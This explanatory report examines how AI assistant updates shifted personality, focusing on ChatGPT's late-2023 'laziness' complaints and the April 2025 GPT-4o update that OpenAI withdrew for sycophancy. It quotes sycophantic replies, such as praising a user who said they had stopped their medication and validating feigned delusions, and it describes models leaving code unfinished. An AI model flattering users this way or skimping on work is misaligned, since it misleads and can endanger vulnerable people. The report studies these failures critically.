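# Personality shifts from AI model updates that release testing missed

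## What is an assistant's personality, and how does an update change it?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text a word or part of a word at a time. Companies keep changing these models after release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year, all focused on personality and helpfulness. Most updates attract little notice, but a few have changed an assistant's manner in ways that pre-release tests did not stop. The best documented is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within days because it made the model flatter users.

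An assistant's manner matters because many people use assistants for more than looking things up. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported complaints from users who had lost older models that served them as therapists, friends and romantic partners. An assistant that agrees with everything can do much more harm to someone in a crisis than to someone drafting an email.

### Personality as observable behaviour

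An assistant's personality is the stable pattern of tone, warmth, agreeableness, candour and effort in its responses. Effort is included because an assistant that starts writing half a program and leaving the rest to the user has changed, just like one that becomes curt. A personality shift is a change in that pattern between two versions or two dates, whether or not the developer intended it. A missed shift is one that release testing did not flag, or flagged too weakly to stop the release.

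These definitions cover only what an observer can see in the answers, so they apply whether or not a language model has any inner character. Applying them requires a fair number of answers, because a model calculates a probability for each possible next word and then picks one at random, as Anthropic explains in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). An unchanged model can therefore give a warm reply to a question one day and a dry reply to the same question the next.

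The traits models report do not reliably predict what they do, according to *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025). Giving a model a persona steered how it described itself but had little or inconsistent effect on its behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined when self-reports work. It gave 11 models the Big Five questionnaire, the standard inventory of broad human traits such as extraversion and agreeableness. In the same conversation, the models did tasks that tested risk-taking, honesty, implicit bias and sycophancy (telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them). Of the 88 combinations of model, task and trait, 3 showed a statistically significant link between self-report and behaviour, and 2 of those ran opposite to the direction theory predicts. Chance alone would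 produce about 4 significant links at the usual 5% threshold.

Narrower questions about the task at hand predicted behaviour better. Excluding implicit bias, their average correlation with behaviour was 0.40, about the same as for such questions in people. For sycophancy, the correlation collapsed when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations. This matters for updates because a developer who asks a new model whether it flatters people does so in a different conversation from the ones its users will have.

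Personality in this sense is also largely separate from the substance of an answer. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained small open models to take on 11 personas, including sarcastic, loving, poetic and sycophantic ones. They showed how several versions of one model answered a person who asked where to buy steroids. All of them declined to help, but one joked about the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, another gently suggested healthier approaches, and a third talked about rivers carving stone.

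To measure such differences without relying on a model's description of itself, Maiya and colleagues gave a model two trait words from a list of about 150 and told it to adopt one without revealing which. The model then answered a real user's prompt, and a second model judged which of the two traits the answer displayed. The researchers used 25,000 of these judgments to calculate an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players, for each trait. Comparing the ratings before and after training shows which traits became more or less common.

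### How developers build an update

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. It can then continue a passage fluently, but it makes a poor assistant because it may follow a question with more questions, as text often does. Post-training turns it into an assistant, mainly through example answers and reinforcement learning. Developers do the most to shape its personality at this stage.

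OpenAI describes post-training as two steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or by existing models. It picks up the style of those responses as well as their content. The second is reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and the training system scores each one and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This repeats over many prompts.

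A score of this kind is called a reward signal, and OpenAI uses several at once. They measure whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, liked by users, and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The weight given to each signal matters as much as the choice of signals.

OpenAI gives no formula, but a weighted sum is the simplest way to picture the effect. Suppose a user has made a mistake, and the model writes one answer that corrects it and another that goes along with it. Using invented numbers, the correcting answer scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for user approval, while the agreeable one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If correctness counts for 80% of the total and approval for 20%, the correcting answer scores higher overall, 0.80 to 0.66. If the two count equally, the agreeable answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65, and training pushes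 the model towards it. Changing a weight could therefore make the assistant more agreeable even if the developer changed it for a good reason unrelated to tone.

Developers also shape personality on purpose, a practice known as character training. The big laboratories do not publish their full recipes, so the open version by Maiya and colleagues is useful as a worked example:

- The researchers write about ten first-person statements that describe the character they want.
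- A larger model answers prompts while following those statements, and the model in training answers the same prompts without them. Training then favours the first set of answers over the second.
- The partly trained model writes reflections on its own character and holds conversations with itself, 12,000 transcripts in all, and a further round of fine-tuning uses these as examples.

The method had little or no effect on common benchmarks of general ability. The models were small, and a commercial update changes many more things at once. Still, if training can make an assistant markedly more sarcastic or flattering while its benchmark scores barely change, those scores are a poor way to detect personality shifts.

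A typical update at OpenAI contains many minor adjustments to the training process, such as a new source of data or an extra reward signal. Teams often test these adjustments independently. The last step is to combine them into a single candidate model and evaluate it. The combined model can have problems even if each adjustment tested well. Two adjustments that each make the model slightly more agreeable can together cause a change that users notice, and the tests on the combined model have to catch it.

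### Changes outside the model

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Changes in at least four other places can also alter an assistant's behaviour, even if the weights stay the same.

The system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message, can alter tone without any training. For example, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a system prompt edit of 22 January 2026 that was meant to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. The reasoning-effort setting controls how long a model works on a problem before it answers, so a lower setting makes replies faster and sometimes shallower. Anthropic warns in *Model IDs and versioning* that serving software, which includes safety filters and the code that picks each word, can cause minor differences in behaviour even when the weights are unchanged. Routing determines which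 of several models handles a message. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI continued to train GPT-5's router on live signals such as how often users switched models.

From the outside, these changes can look exactly like a new model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) classes them as changes to the system layer, not the model layer, and uses the term "silent update" for any change in behaviour that a provider makes without a public notice naming the version and date.

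### Snapshots and aliases

To say that a model has changed, you have to know which version was answering before and which is answering now. A model's name can refer to a snapshot, which is one fixed version of the model, or it can be an alias, which the provider can point at a newer snapshot.

The difference mostly concerns software developers, whose programs send requests to models through an interface called an API. OpenAI lists the short name, or alias, gpt-5.5 beside the dated snapshot gpt-5.5-2026-04-23 and recommends snapshots to customers who want consistent behaviour. Customers who use an alias get whichever snapshot OpenAI currently assigns to it. On 27 March 2025 OpenAI moved the alias chatgpt-4o-latest to a new snapshot with, in its words, "a clearer communication style", and any program that called the alias got the new style with no change to its own code. The Chinese developer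 DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months, by Abraham and Bucknall's count.

You can't reliably tell from a model's name whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, because the company dropped dates from its snapshot names with the 4.6 generation. A snapshot fixes the model's weights and, according to Anthropic, its configuration, but the serving software can still change.

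### The usual release checks

Developers test a new version before releasing it to everyone. In May 2025, OpenAI described four kinds of check, which make a reasonable template for the industry. Anthropic has described a similar routine of benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and a first release to a small group.

Offline evaluations test a model on fixed sets of prompts before any user sees it. OpenAI's sets cover mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the company treats the results as a proxy for how useful the model will be. Because the prompts stay the same, a developer can compare versions directly, but the evaluations can only detect what someone thought to test for.

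In expert spot checks, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", experienced staff hold unscripted conversations with the new model and judge whether it responds helpfully and respectfully. These checks are meant to catch problems that automated tests don't detect. They produce impressions, which are hard to compare with numerical scores.

Safety evaluations test whether the model could do serious harm, and a bad result can block a launch. When OpenAI wrote its account, the tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health, and checked its most advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It had tests for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a release.

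In an A/B test, some users get the new version while others keep the old one. OpenAI compares the two using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between side-by-side answers, and usage patterns. This is the only one of the four checks that involves ordinary users with their own purposes. It measures what they like and how much they use the product, and a flattering assistant may do well on both.

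### Four situations behind one complaint

When users say that an assistant has changed, any of four things may have happened. Each requires different evidence and a different remedy, but people often conflate them in public debate.

Training can produce a change that nobody intended. In late 2025, OpenAI's models began using goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company traced the habit largely to a reward signal designed to encourage a playful, "nerdy" style. The evidence in such cases is in the training data and reward scores, which outsiders rarely see.

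A developer can also change an assistant deliberately and misjudge the effects. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming assistant, because long waits were making the program appear frozen. Users found the assistant less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the decision in April, as it recounted in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. A change like this can still be a missed shift because, although the company knew what it had altered, its tests had led it to expect only a slight loss of quality.

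Some changes come from faults in settings or serving, which can be fixed without retraining the model. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI deliberately shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking on two settings because users seemed to prefer faster replies. The same update mistakenly shortened it on a third setting, Extended, which people choose when they want the model to think longer. OpenAI restored that setting on 4 February.

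Users also perceive some changes for which nobody has demonstrated a cause. The usual example is the complaints in late 2023 that ChatGPT had become lazy. Random variation between answers guarantees some bad runs, and people who have read that an assistant is getting worse may start to notice its failures more. Such complaints can still be right. For example, in early August 2025 Anthropic received reports of poorer answers from Claude that it could not at first distinguish from the ordinary variation in feedback. The reports persisted, and the company opened an investigation later that month and found three separate bugs.

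## Did ChatGPT become lazier in late 2023?

In the last weeks of 2023, many users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy and was leaving work unfinished. Measurements from the time give the complaint some support for programming tasks, but nobody has demonstrated the cause. There is very little evidence for the best-known explanation, that the model was imitating people who slow down for the winter holidays.

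Most of the complaints were about code. The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* describes a growing number of reports of bad or incomplete answers, especially to programming requests. When a user wanted a complete function, the model might write only a template with a comment such as "add logic here". CIO Dive quoted Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, who had run informal tests and thought the complaints might be true. He found that the system could still do the tasks but prompted users to do the work themselves.

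Other complaints fit the label "lazy" less well. Some users said the model had become less creative or could no longer stay in a role. *Sam Altman says ChatGPT 'should now be much less lazy!'* (Nagpaul, 2024) quotes a Reddit user who asked for three or four sentences and got ten. The narrower claim about unfinished code is the one worth testing.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI responded on 8 December 2023 from the ChatGPT account on X. It wrote that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that the laziness "certainly isn't intentional". It added that model behaviour can be unpredictable and that it was looking into a fix.

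This puzzled people, and one asked how a model could change if nobody had changed it. OpenAI replied that it did not mean the model had "somehow changed itself". It said that perhaps only some prompts now got worse answers, and that customers and employees might take a long time to notice the pattern. Blake quotes the full reply in *OpenAI confirms ChatGPT has been getting 'lazier'*. He also takes the first post to mean that ChatGPT became lazier because it had gone a month without an update, which OpenAI did not claim.

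OpenAI's statement rules out a change to the model between 11 November and 8 December, but the 11 November update itself, or GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had announced five days earlier, could still have made ChatGPT less thorough on certain prompts. Users would then have noticed gradually, as they happened to send those prompts. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* places some of the reports of refused tasks after Thanksgiving (23 November), which fits this explanation.

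OpenAI's other posts that week help explain how its tests could have missed such a change. It wrote that separate training runs can produce models with noticeably different personalities, writing styles and refusal habits, even when they use the same data. A model can pass the offline evaluations and A/B tests that OpenAI relied on while giving worse answers to a minority of prompts, because gains on other prompts outweigh the losses.

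### Was GPT-4 Turbo less thorough?

The best measurement from the time comes from aider, an open-source program that sends a user's code to a language model and applies the edits that come back. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* introduced a benchmark of 89 Python tasks that tend to provoke lazy answers. In each task, the model has to move a block of code out of a large class into a separate function, which is mostly cutting and pasting but requires writing out a lot of code. An automatic check compares the size of the new function with the original, so a model fails if it writes "include original method body" instead of the code.

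With aider's usual edit format, the November version of GPT-4 Turbo passed 20% of the tasks and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 passed 26%. The comparison is unfair to the older model because 28% of the files were too large for it to read. It passed about 36% of the rest. That suggests the new model was less thorough, although the files the older model could read were smaller and so probably easier.

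The scores also reflect problems other than laziness. GPT-4 Turbo failed about 71 tasks but wrote lazy comments on only 12, so most of its failures must have been of another kind, such as edits that did not apply cleanly.

Aider then changed only the format in which it asked for edits, switching to the unified diff, a standard format for listing added and removed lines of code. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 20% to 61%, and the number of tasks with lazy comments fell from 12 to 4. The June model's score rose from 26% to 59%. Neither model had changed, so both could already do far more of the work than they had done under the old instructions.

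If instructions matter that much, an edit to ChatGPT's system prompt could have made it lazier without any update to the model. OpenAI's December post covered only the model, so it doesn't rule this out. But a system prompt change can't be the whole explanation, because aider used GPT-4 Turbo through the API, with its own system prompt, and got lazy comments there too.

Users tried to fix the problem with prompts. One told ChatGPT that he had no fingers and needed it to write everything out. Aider tested a similar prompt, which said that the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 and was traumatised by truncated code. The prompt lowered the scores in both formats. CIO Dive mentions a user who got longer answers by offering a tip, but a longer answer can still leave out code the user needs.

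Another theory was that OpenAI wanted to save money. Semafor noted that shorter answers require less computing, and The Decoder reported a hypothesis that OpenAI had distilled GPT-4 Turbo, meaning it had trained a cheaper model to imitate a more expensive one. Neither had evidence that OpenAI deliberately made answers less complete, though a cheaper model might be less thorough without anyone intending it.

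### Chance and selective attention

An unfinished answer doesn't by itself show that ChatGPT changed in late 2023, because earlier and later models had similar problems. The Decoder traces complaints about GPT-4's performance back to the summer of 2023, and the June version also did badly on aider's tasks. *LIFEBench* (2025) describes later models that decline writing tasks as too long or supply an outline instead of the text. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) found answers that were much shorter and less complete than the prompt required, and suggests that human raters may have taught models to be brief by marking down long-winded answers.

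A user who received half a function in December 2023 could see that the model was sometimes lazy, but needed answers to the same prompts from before the update to tell whether it had become lazier. Few users keep such records, so selective attention probably inflated the number of complaints. Selective attention does not explain the results from aider, which gave both models the same tasks.

In *ChatLog* (2023), Tu and colleagues tracked ChatGPT's performance on standard language tasks over several months of 2023. They found abrupt changes between March and April and between June and July, with stability in between, and inferred that OpenAI had probably updated the model. Similar regular tests on long coding tasks, started before 11 November, could have shown whether ChatGPT's answers changed on that date.

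### The winter-break idea

Someone replying to OpenAI's December post wondered whether language models get seasonal depression. A model learns from human writing, and people may do less work in December. If the system prompt includes the date, the model might write the way people do at that time of year. This would also explain how ChatGPT could change without an update, since the date changes every day.

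Rob Lynch, a developer, tested the idea on GPT-4 Turbo through the API. He paired one prompt, which asked for code to perform a machine-learning task without the usual software libraries, with two system prompts, one giving the month as May and the other as December. He collected 477 answers for each month. The May answers averaged 4,298 in length and the December answers 4,086, about 5% less. (The Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* gives the unit as characters.) Lynch reported a p-value below 0.000000228. If the month made no difference, a gap this large would turn up less than once in four million such experiments.

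Others could not reproduce the result. The Ximalaya Technology Team describes an attempt with 80 answers per month that gave a p-value of about 0.089, above the usual 0.05 threshold. This is weaker evidence against Lynch than it looks. His figures imply a gap of about a third of a standard deviation between the two months, and an experiment with 80 answers per month would reach the threshold for a real gap of that size only a little more than half the time.

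Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told CIO Dive that the difference was small and "could well just be due to chance". That seems unlikely for Lynch's sample. A more serious problem is that he tested only one coding prompt and two months. Changing any detail of a system prompt can alter the answers, so a difference between May and December does not show that winter caused it.

Later work makes this objection stronger. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) gave six open models the same test questions and changed only the date in the system prompt. Switching between two ordinary dates from 2024 to 2026 changed whether the model was right on 6.6% of the items in a typical test, but the overall score moved by only about two percentage points because the changes mostly cancelled out. For one small Llama model, January dates altered the output five times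 as much as a typical date. GPT-4 Turbo was not among the six, but the results suggest that Lynch could have found a real effect of the date that had nothing to do with holidays. A proper test of the winter-break idea would need many prompts and all twelve months.

Even if the effect is real, it doesn't match the complaints well. Users complained that ChatGPT left functions empty, but Lynch measured length, and an answer that is 5% shorter may still contain all the code the user asked for.

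### The updates of early 2024

On 25 January 2024, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4 Turbo. According to OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024), it completed tasks such as writing code more thoroughly than the November version, and the company intended it to reduce cases of "laziness" in which the model doesn't finish a task. The announcement gives benchmark scores for two other new models but no figures for laziness.

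Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* reports that on the 89 tasks aider ran, the January model did better than the November one with the older edit format but worse with unified diffs, which gave both models their best results. Aider judged the January model lazier overall. Someone testing only the older format would have concluded that OpenAI's fix had worked.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X on 4 February that ChatGPT "should now be much less lazy", according to Nagpaul. This does not strictly conflict with aider's claim, because aider had tested a version for software developers, not ChatGPT. In April, however, aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024) found the next version "much more prone" to lazy coding than the two before it, so the problem remained after whatever changes OpenAI had made in January.

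### Changed behaviour and lost ability

A similar argument had taken place a few months earlier. In July 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and its cheaper predecessor, GPT-3.5. They sent the same prompts to both snapshots, with a setting that kept random variation low. The final version of their study reports these results for GPT-4:

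| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Says correctly whether a number is prime (1,000 numbers) | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counts the "happy numbers" in an interval, a digit puzzle (500 intervals) | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Gives an opinion on a poll question (1,506 questions) | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Answers a sensitive question directly (100 questions) | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Writes code that runs as delivered and passes its tests (50 problems) | 52.0% | 10.0% |
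| The same code after removal of surrounding text | 52.0% | 70.0% |
| Answers questions that require several Wikipedia searches | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Answers US medical licensing questions correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |

GPT-3.5 often moved the other way. On prime numbers, for instance, it improved from 49.6% to 76.2%.

Chen and colleagues also checked how much of the difference might be noise. GPT-3.5 gave a different answer to 27% of the poll questions in June than in March. When they ran each snapshot twice, the answers differed between runs on 2.8% of the questions for the March snapshot and 7.0% for the June snapshot. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this check the closest published counterpart to its own test for false alarms. Most participants in the laziness debate had no such baseline.

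Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that it showed only a change in behaviour. A model can have a capability without using it in response to a particular prompt. They argued that capabilities come mainly from pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat for every update, while the cheaper training that follows can change behaviour dramatically.

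The June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running when Chen and colleagues submitted it unedited. With the marks removed, 70% of its programs passed, compared with 52% for the March version. The model had become better at programming but worse at following the instruction to provide only code. Narayanan and Kapoor had criticised the first version of the study for not checking whether the code was correct, and the final version includes this check.

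The prime-number result is harder to interpret. The study originally tested 500 numbers, all prime, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from about 97% in March to under 3% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and got the reverse pattern. The March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". They concluded that both versions were guessing and that only the usual guess had changed.

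Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers and still found a large drop, from 84.0% to 51.1%. This is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's result because the two groups tested different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any number with a factor below 30, and only about 5% of the composites in their range are that hard. Chen and colleagues drew a random sample, so most of their composites were easier. The March version could recognise at least some of these by working through the steps. For example, it rejected 16,450 because the number is even.

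The June version had largely stopped showing its steps. Its average answer length fell from 638 characters to 4, although the prompt told it to think step by step. When Chen and colleagues left out that instruction, the March version was only 59.6% accurate, against 51.0% for June, so most of the original gap depended on whether the model wrote out its working. This looks much like what users later called laziness. A change in behaviour can still do harm, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it is little comfort to frustrated users to hear that the model still has the ability but now needs a different prompt.

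The argument about pre-training does not fully apply to November 2023. GPT-4 Turbo had more recent knowledge than GPT-4 and could read much longer inputs, so it may have differed in ability as well as behaviour. Aider's experiment with edit formats is better evidence that its laziness was largely behavioural, because the same model tripled its score with a different format.

### The most likely cause

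The most plausible explanation is that GPT-4 Turbo, as OpenAI released it that November, was less thorough than its predecessor on long coding tasks. This would explain the timing, aider's results and OpenAI's decision to release a model meant to be less lazy. If so, release testing missed the change. But aider compared versions available to software developers, so its benchmark can't show how ChatGPT itself behaved before and after 11 November.

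OpenAI could have made that comparison using its own A/B tests and usage data. In January 2024 it announced a fix for laziness without identifying a cause, and outsiders still don't know whether the training data, the reward signals, the cheaper model or something else was responsible.

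## What happened to GPT-4o in April 2025?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it more sycophantic. The company confirmed the problem, withdrew the update within five days of starting the rollout, and published two accounts of what had gone wrong. It blamed a combination of training changes, including a new reward signal based on users' ratings. That explanation is plausible, but OpenAI has published no experiment to support it, and the model was probably too flattering before the update as well.

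### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI rolled out the GPT-4o update on 24 and 25 April. Its release notes for 25 April listed better decisions about when to save memories (details about a user that ChatGPT keeps for later conversations), stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". Sam Altman wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". According to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025), OpenAI shared no new benchmark results because the improvements were hard to quantify.

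Some users were already complaining about flattery. According to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025), one wrote that same Friday that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately". Altman agreed and said he would fix it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) quotes him as admitting that GPT-4o "glazes too much", slang for flattering someone excessively.

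Over the weekend, users posted screenshots on X and Reddit of GPT-4o's extravagant praise. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback on both days, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly while it prepared a full rollback.

Willison (2025) soon published the system prompts from before and after the edit in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. A user had extracted both from ChatGPT. The old prompt included the instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one included the instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later said that the "vibe" phrase had not caused the problem, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. The phrase had seemed a likely cause, especially after Aidan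 McLaughlin of OpenAI wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects".

A new system prompt could not fully undo what the model had learned. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive cited by The Decoder, pointed out that if training makes a model sycophantic, the tendency stays in its weights regardless of the prompt.

On Monday 28 April OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version overnight, and paying users later on Tuesday 29 April. OpenAI published its first, short account of the problem that day and a much longer one on Friday 2 May.

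### How the model behaved

Many of the examples that spread online were jokes or deliberate tests. When one Reddit user proposed selling excrement on a stick as a gag gift, ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it (VentureBeat, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*, 2025). When another user claimed to have sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster, ChatGPT replied that the user had made a clear choice, which was not "wrong" but "just revealing" (CNN, 2025).

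Other replies could have been dangerous if the user was serious. When someone wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and were on a spiritual awakening journey, ChatGPT answered, "I am so proud of you." It is unclear whether this person had stopped or was testing the model. OpenAI declined to comment on the case to the BBC. In a case VentureBeat describes, ChatGPT praised the clarity and self-trust of a user who was pretending to have paranoid delusions.

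These screenshots show that the model could give such answers, but not how often it did. People share the strangest answers they get, and a user's stored memories or custom instructions may have affected some of them. As with the laziness complaints, a fair test would also have needed the old version's answers to the same messages.

Outsiders had only a few days to make that comparison, and it is unclear whether they could use the new version through the API. Neowin reported that developers could not yet do so, but The Decoder wrote that the alias chatgpt-4o-latest still pointed to the newest ChatGPT model, which would have let them test it.

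The best evidence of a real change is OpenAI's own admission, since the company had both versions and a great deal of usage data. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, described the withdrawn version as "overly flattering or agreeable". Three days later, OpenAI said the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions in ways the company had not intended. Neither account gives the number of conversations affected.

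The wider description fits some of the screenshots better than the word "flattery". In *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, Gerken mentions users who said ChatGPT praised them for being angry at someone who asked for directions. Praising this anger is a more serious fault than praising a bad business idea, because it could worsen a user's conflict with another person.

In a question-and-answer session on Reddit shortly after the rollback, Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said that some users had enjoyed the new personality's outgoing, emoji-rich style, particularly for brainstorming. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, argued that people were talking about GPT-4o's sycophancy only because the model was so bad at it. On this view, more skilful flattery would have been harder to notice, and the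 update might have stayed in use for much longer.

### OpenAI's explanation

In its 29 April account, OpenAI said it had tried to make the model's default personality more intuitive, but had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up records only that an answer pleased someone when they read it, and the same answer may leave them worse off a month later.

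On 2 May OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI said this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the signal can also reward agreement.

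OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not say what the signal measures or how much weaker it became. OpenAI also suggested that memory played a smaller part by making sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Another example with invented numbers shows how far the primary reward has to weaken before flattery wins. The total is again a weighted average, this time of the primary reward and user feedback. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.4 on feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback has weight *w*, the primary reward has weight 1 − *w*, and the totals are:

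- Candid answer: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.8 − 0.4*w*
- Flattering answer: 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.5 + 0.4*w*

The totals are equal when *w* is 0.375. The flattering answer therefore wins once feedback has more than 37.5% of the weight.

Two changes can each pass a test and still cause problems together. In the same example, suppose feedback starts with 20% of the weight and one change raises this to 30%. A second change, perhaps to the training data, makes flattering answers a little more useful, raising their primary reward score from 0.5 to 0.6.

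| Invented version | Weight of feedback | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| More weight on feedback | 30% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| More useful flattery | 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Both changes | 30% | 0.68 | 0.69 |

With either change alone, the candid answer still scores higher in training, but with both, the flattering answer scores 0.01 higher. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model over a very large number of answers, so even a small advantage can change its habits if it recurs across many prompts.

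*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) provides independent theoretical support for the general mechanism. It analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's preferences between answers determine the reward. If people tend to prefer answers that accept their premises, a reward model (a program trained to predict those preferences) can end up rewarding agreement for its own sake.

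The paper then proves that, with the reward held fixed, training a model harder towards high scores increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the high-scoring answers it writes before this training. For example, if 10% of a model's answers are sycophantic but 30% of its highest-scoring answers are, more training will make sycophancy more common. Showing that this happened to GPT-4o would require data on how OpenAI's reward signals scored its answers, which the company has not released.

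OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". It could test the explanation by training versions of the update that each leave out one change, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down reward or the memory changes, and measuring how often each version flatters users. It has published no such experiment, so outsiders can't tell whether the new reward caused most of the increase in flattery or whether the changes had to be combined to produce it.

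Press reporting suggests that the new use of feedback mattered more than the other changes. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They write that teams examined the components of the update, known internally as HH, and found that training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. This conclusion is firmer than the one OpenAI published, but the article does not explain how the teams reached it.

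### Signs of an earlier start

Altman blamed more than the latest update, writing on Sunday 27 April that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). The update before HH came on 27 March, and OpenAI had advertised it as more intuitive, creative and collaborative.

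Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's 'Annoying' Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* (2025) reproduces a user's post of 18 April, six days before the rollout of HH, that called ChatGPT "suddenly the biggest suckup I've ever met". The user could have been one of the few people who received HH early in an A/B test, but a simpler explanation is that they were reacting to the March version. One complaint is weak evidence in any case, and people were also calling other models too positive. Entrepreneur quotes a similar criticism of GPT-4.1, a separate OpenAI model.

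Hill and Valentino-DeVries provide stronger evidence. They report that after withdrawing HH, OpenAI restored the March version, known internally as GG, which was also sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lost its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Publicly, OpenAI said only that users now had an earlier version with more balanced behaviour. Both descriptions can be true if GG was less sycophantic than HH but more sycophantic than the versions before it.

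The problem may have started even earlier. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that in March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. If some of these emails arrived before 27 March, GG can't have caused them.

If the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was new in the April update, OpenAI's explanation can account for why HH was worse than GG, but not for why GG was already too flattering. Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the ratings as a reward for the first time, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years.

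OpenAI had probably trained its models on user approval in some other form before the April update. In its 29 April account, it lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the signals it uses to teach its models, and does not present this as new. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* says that researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their choices to train updates to GPT-4o. If so, the April update may have strengthened an existing pressure towards agreement. OpenAI has not said whether this is right or published a comparison of sycophancy across successive versions of GPT-4o.

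### Evidence of harm

HH was available to all ChatGPT users for about four days, and the revised system prompt limited its effects for roughly half of that time. But OpenAI said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If HH had encouraged one in 100,000 of them to do something dangerous, it would have affected thousands of people. That rate is illustrative, because nobody has published an estimate of how many people the update harmed.

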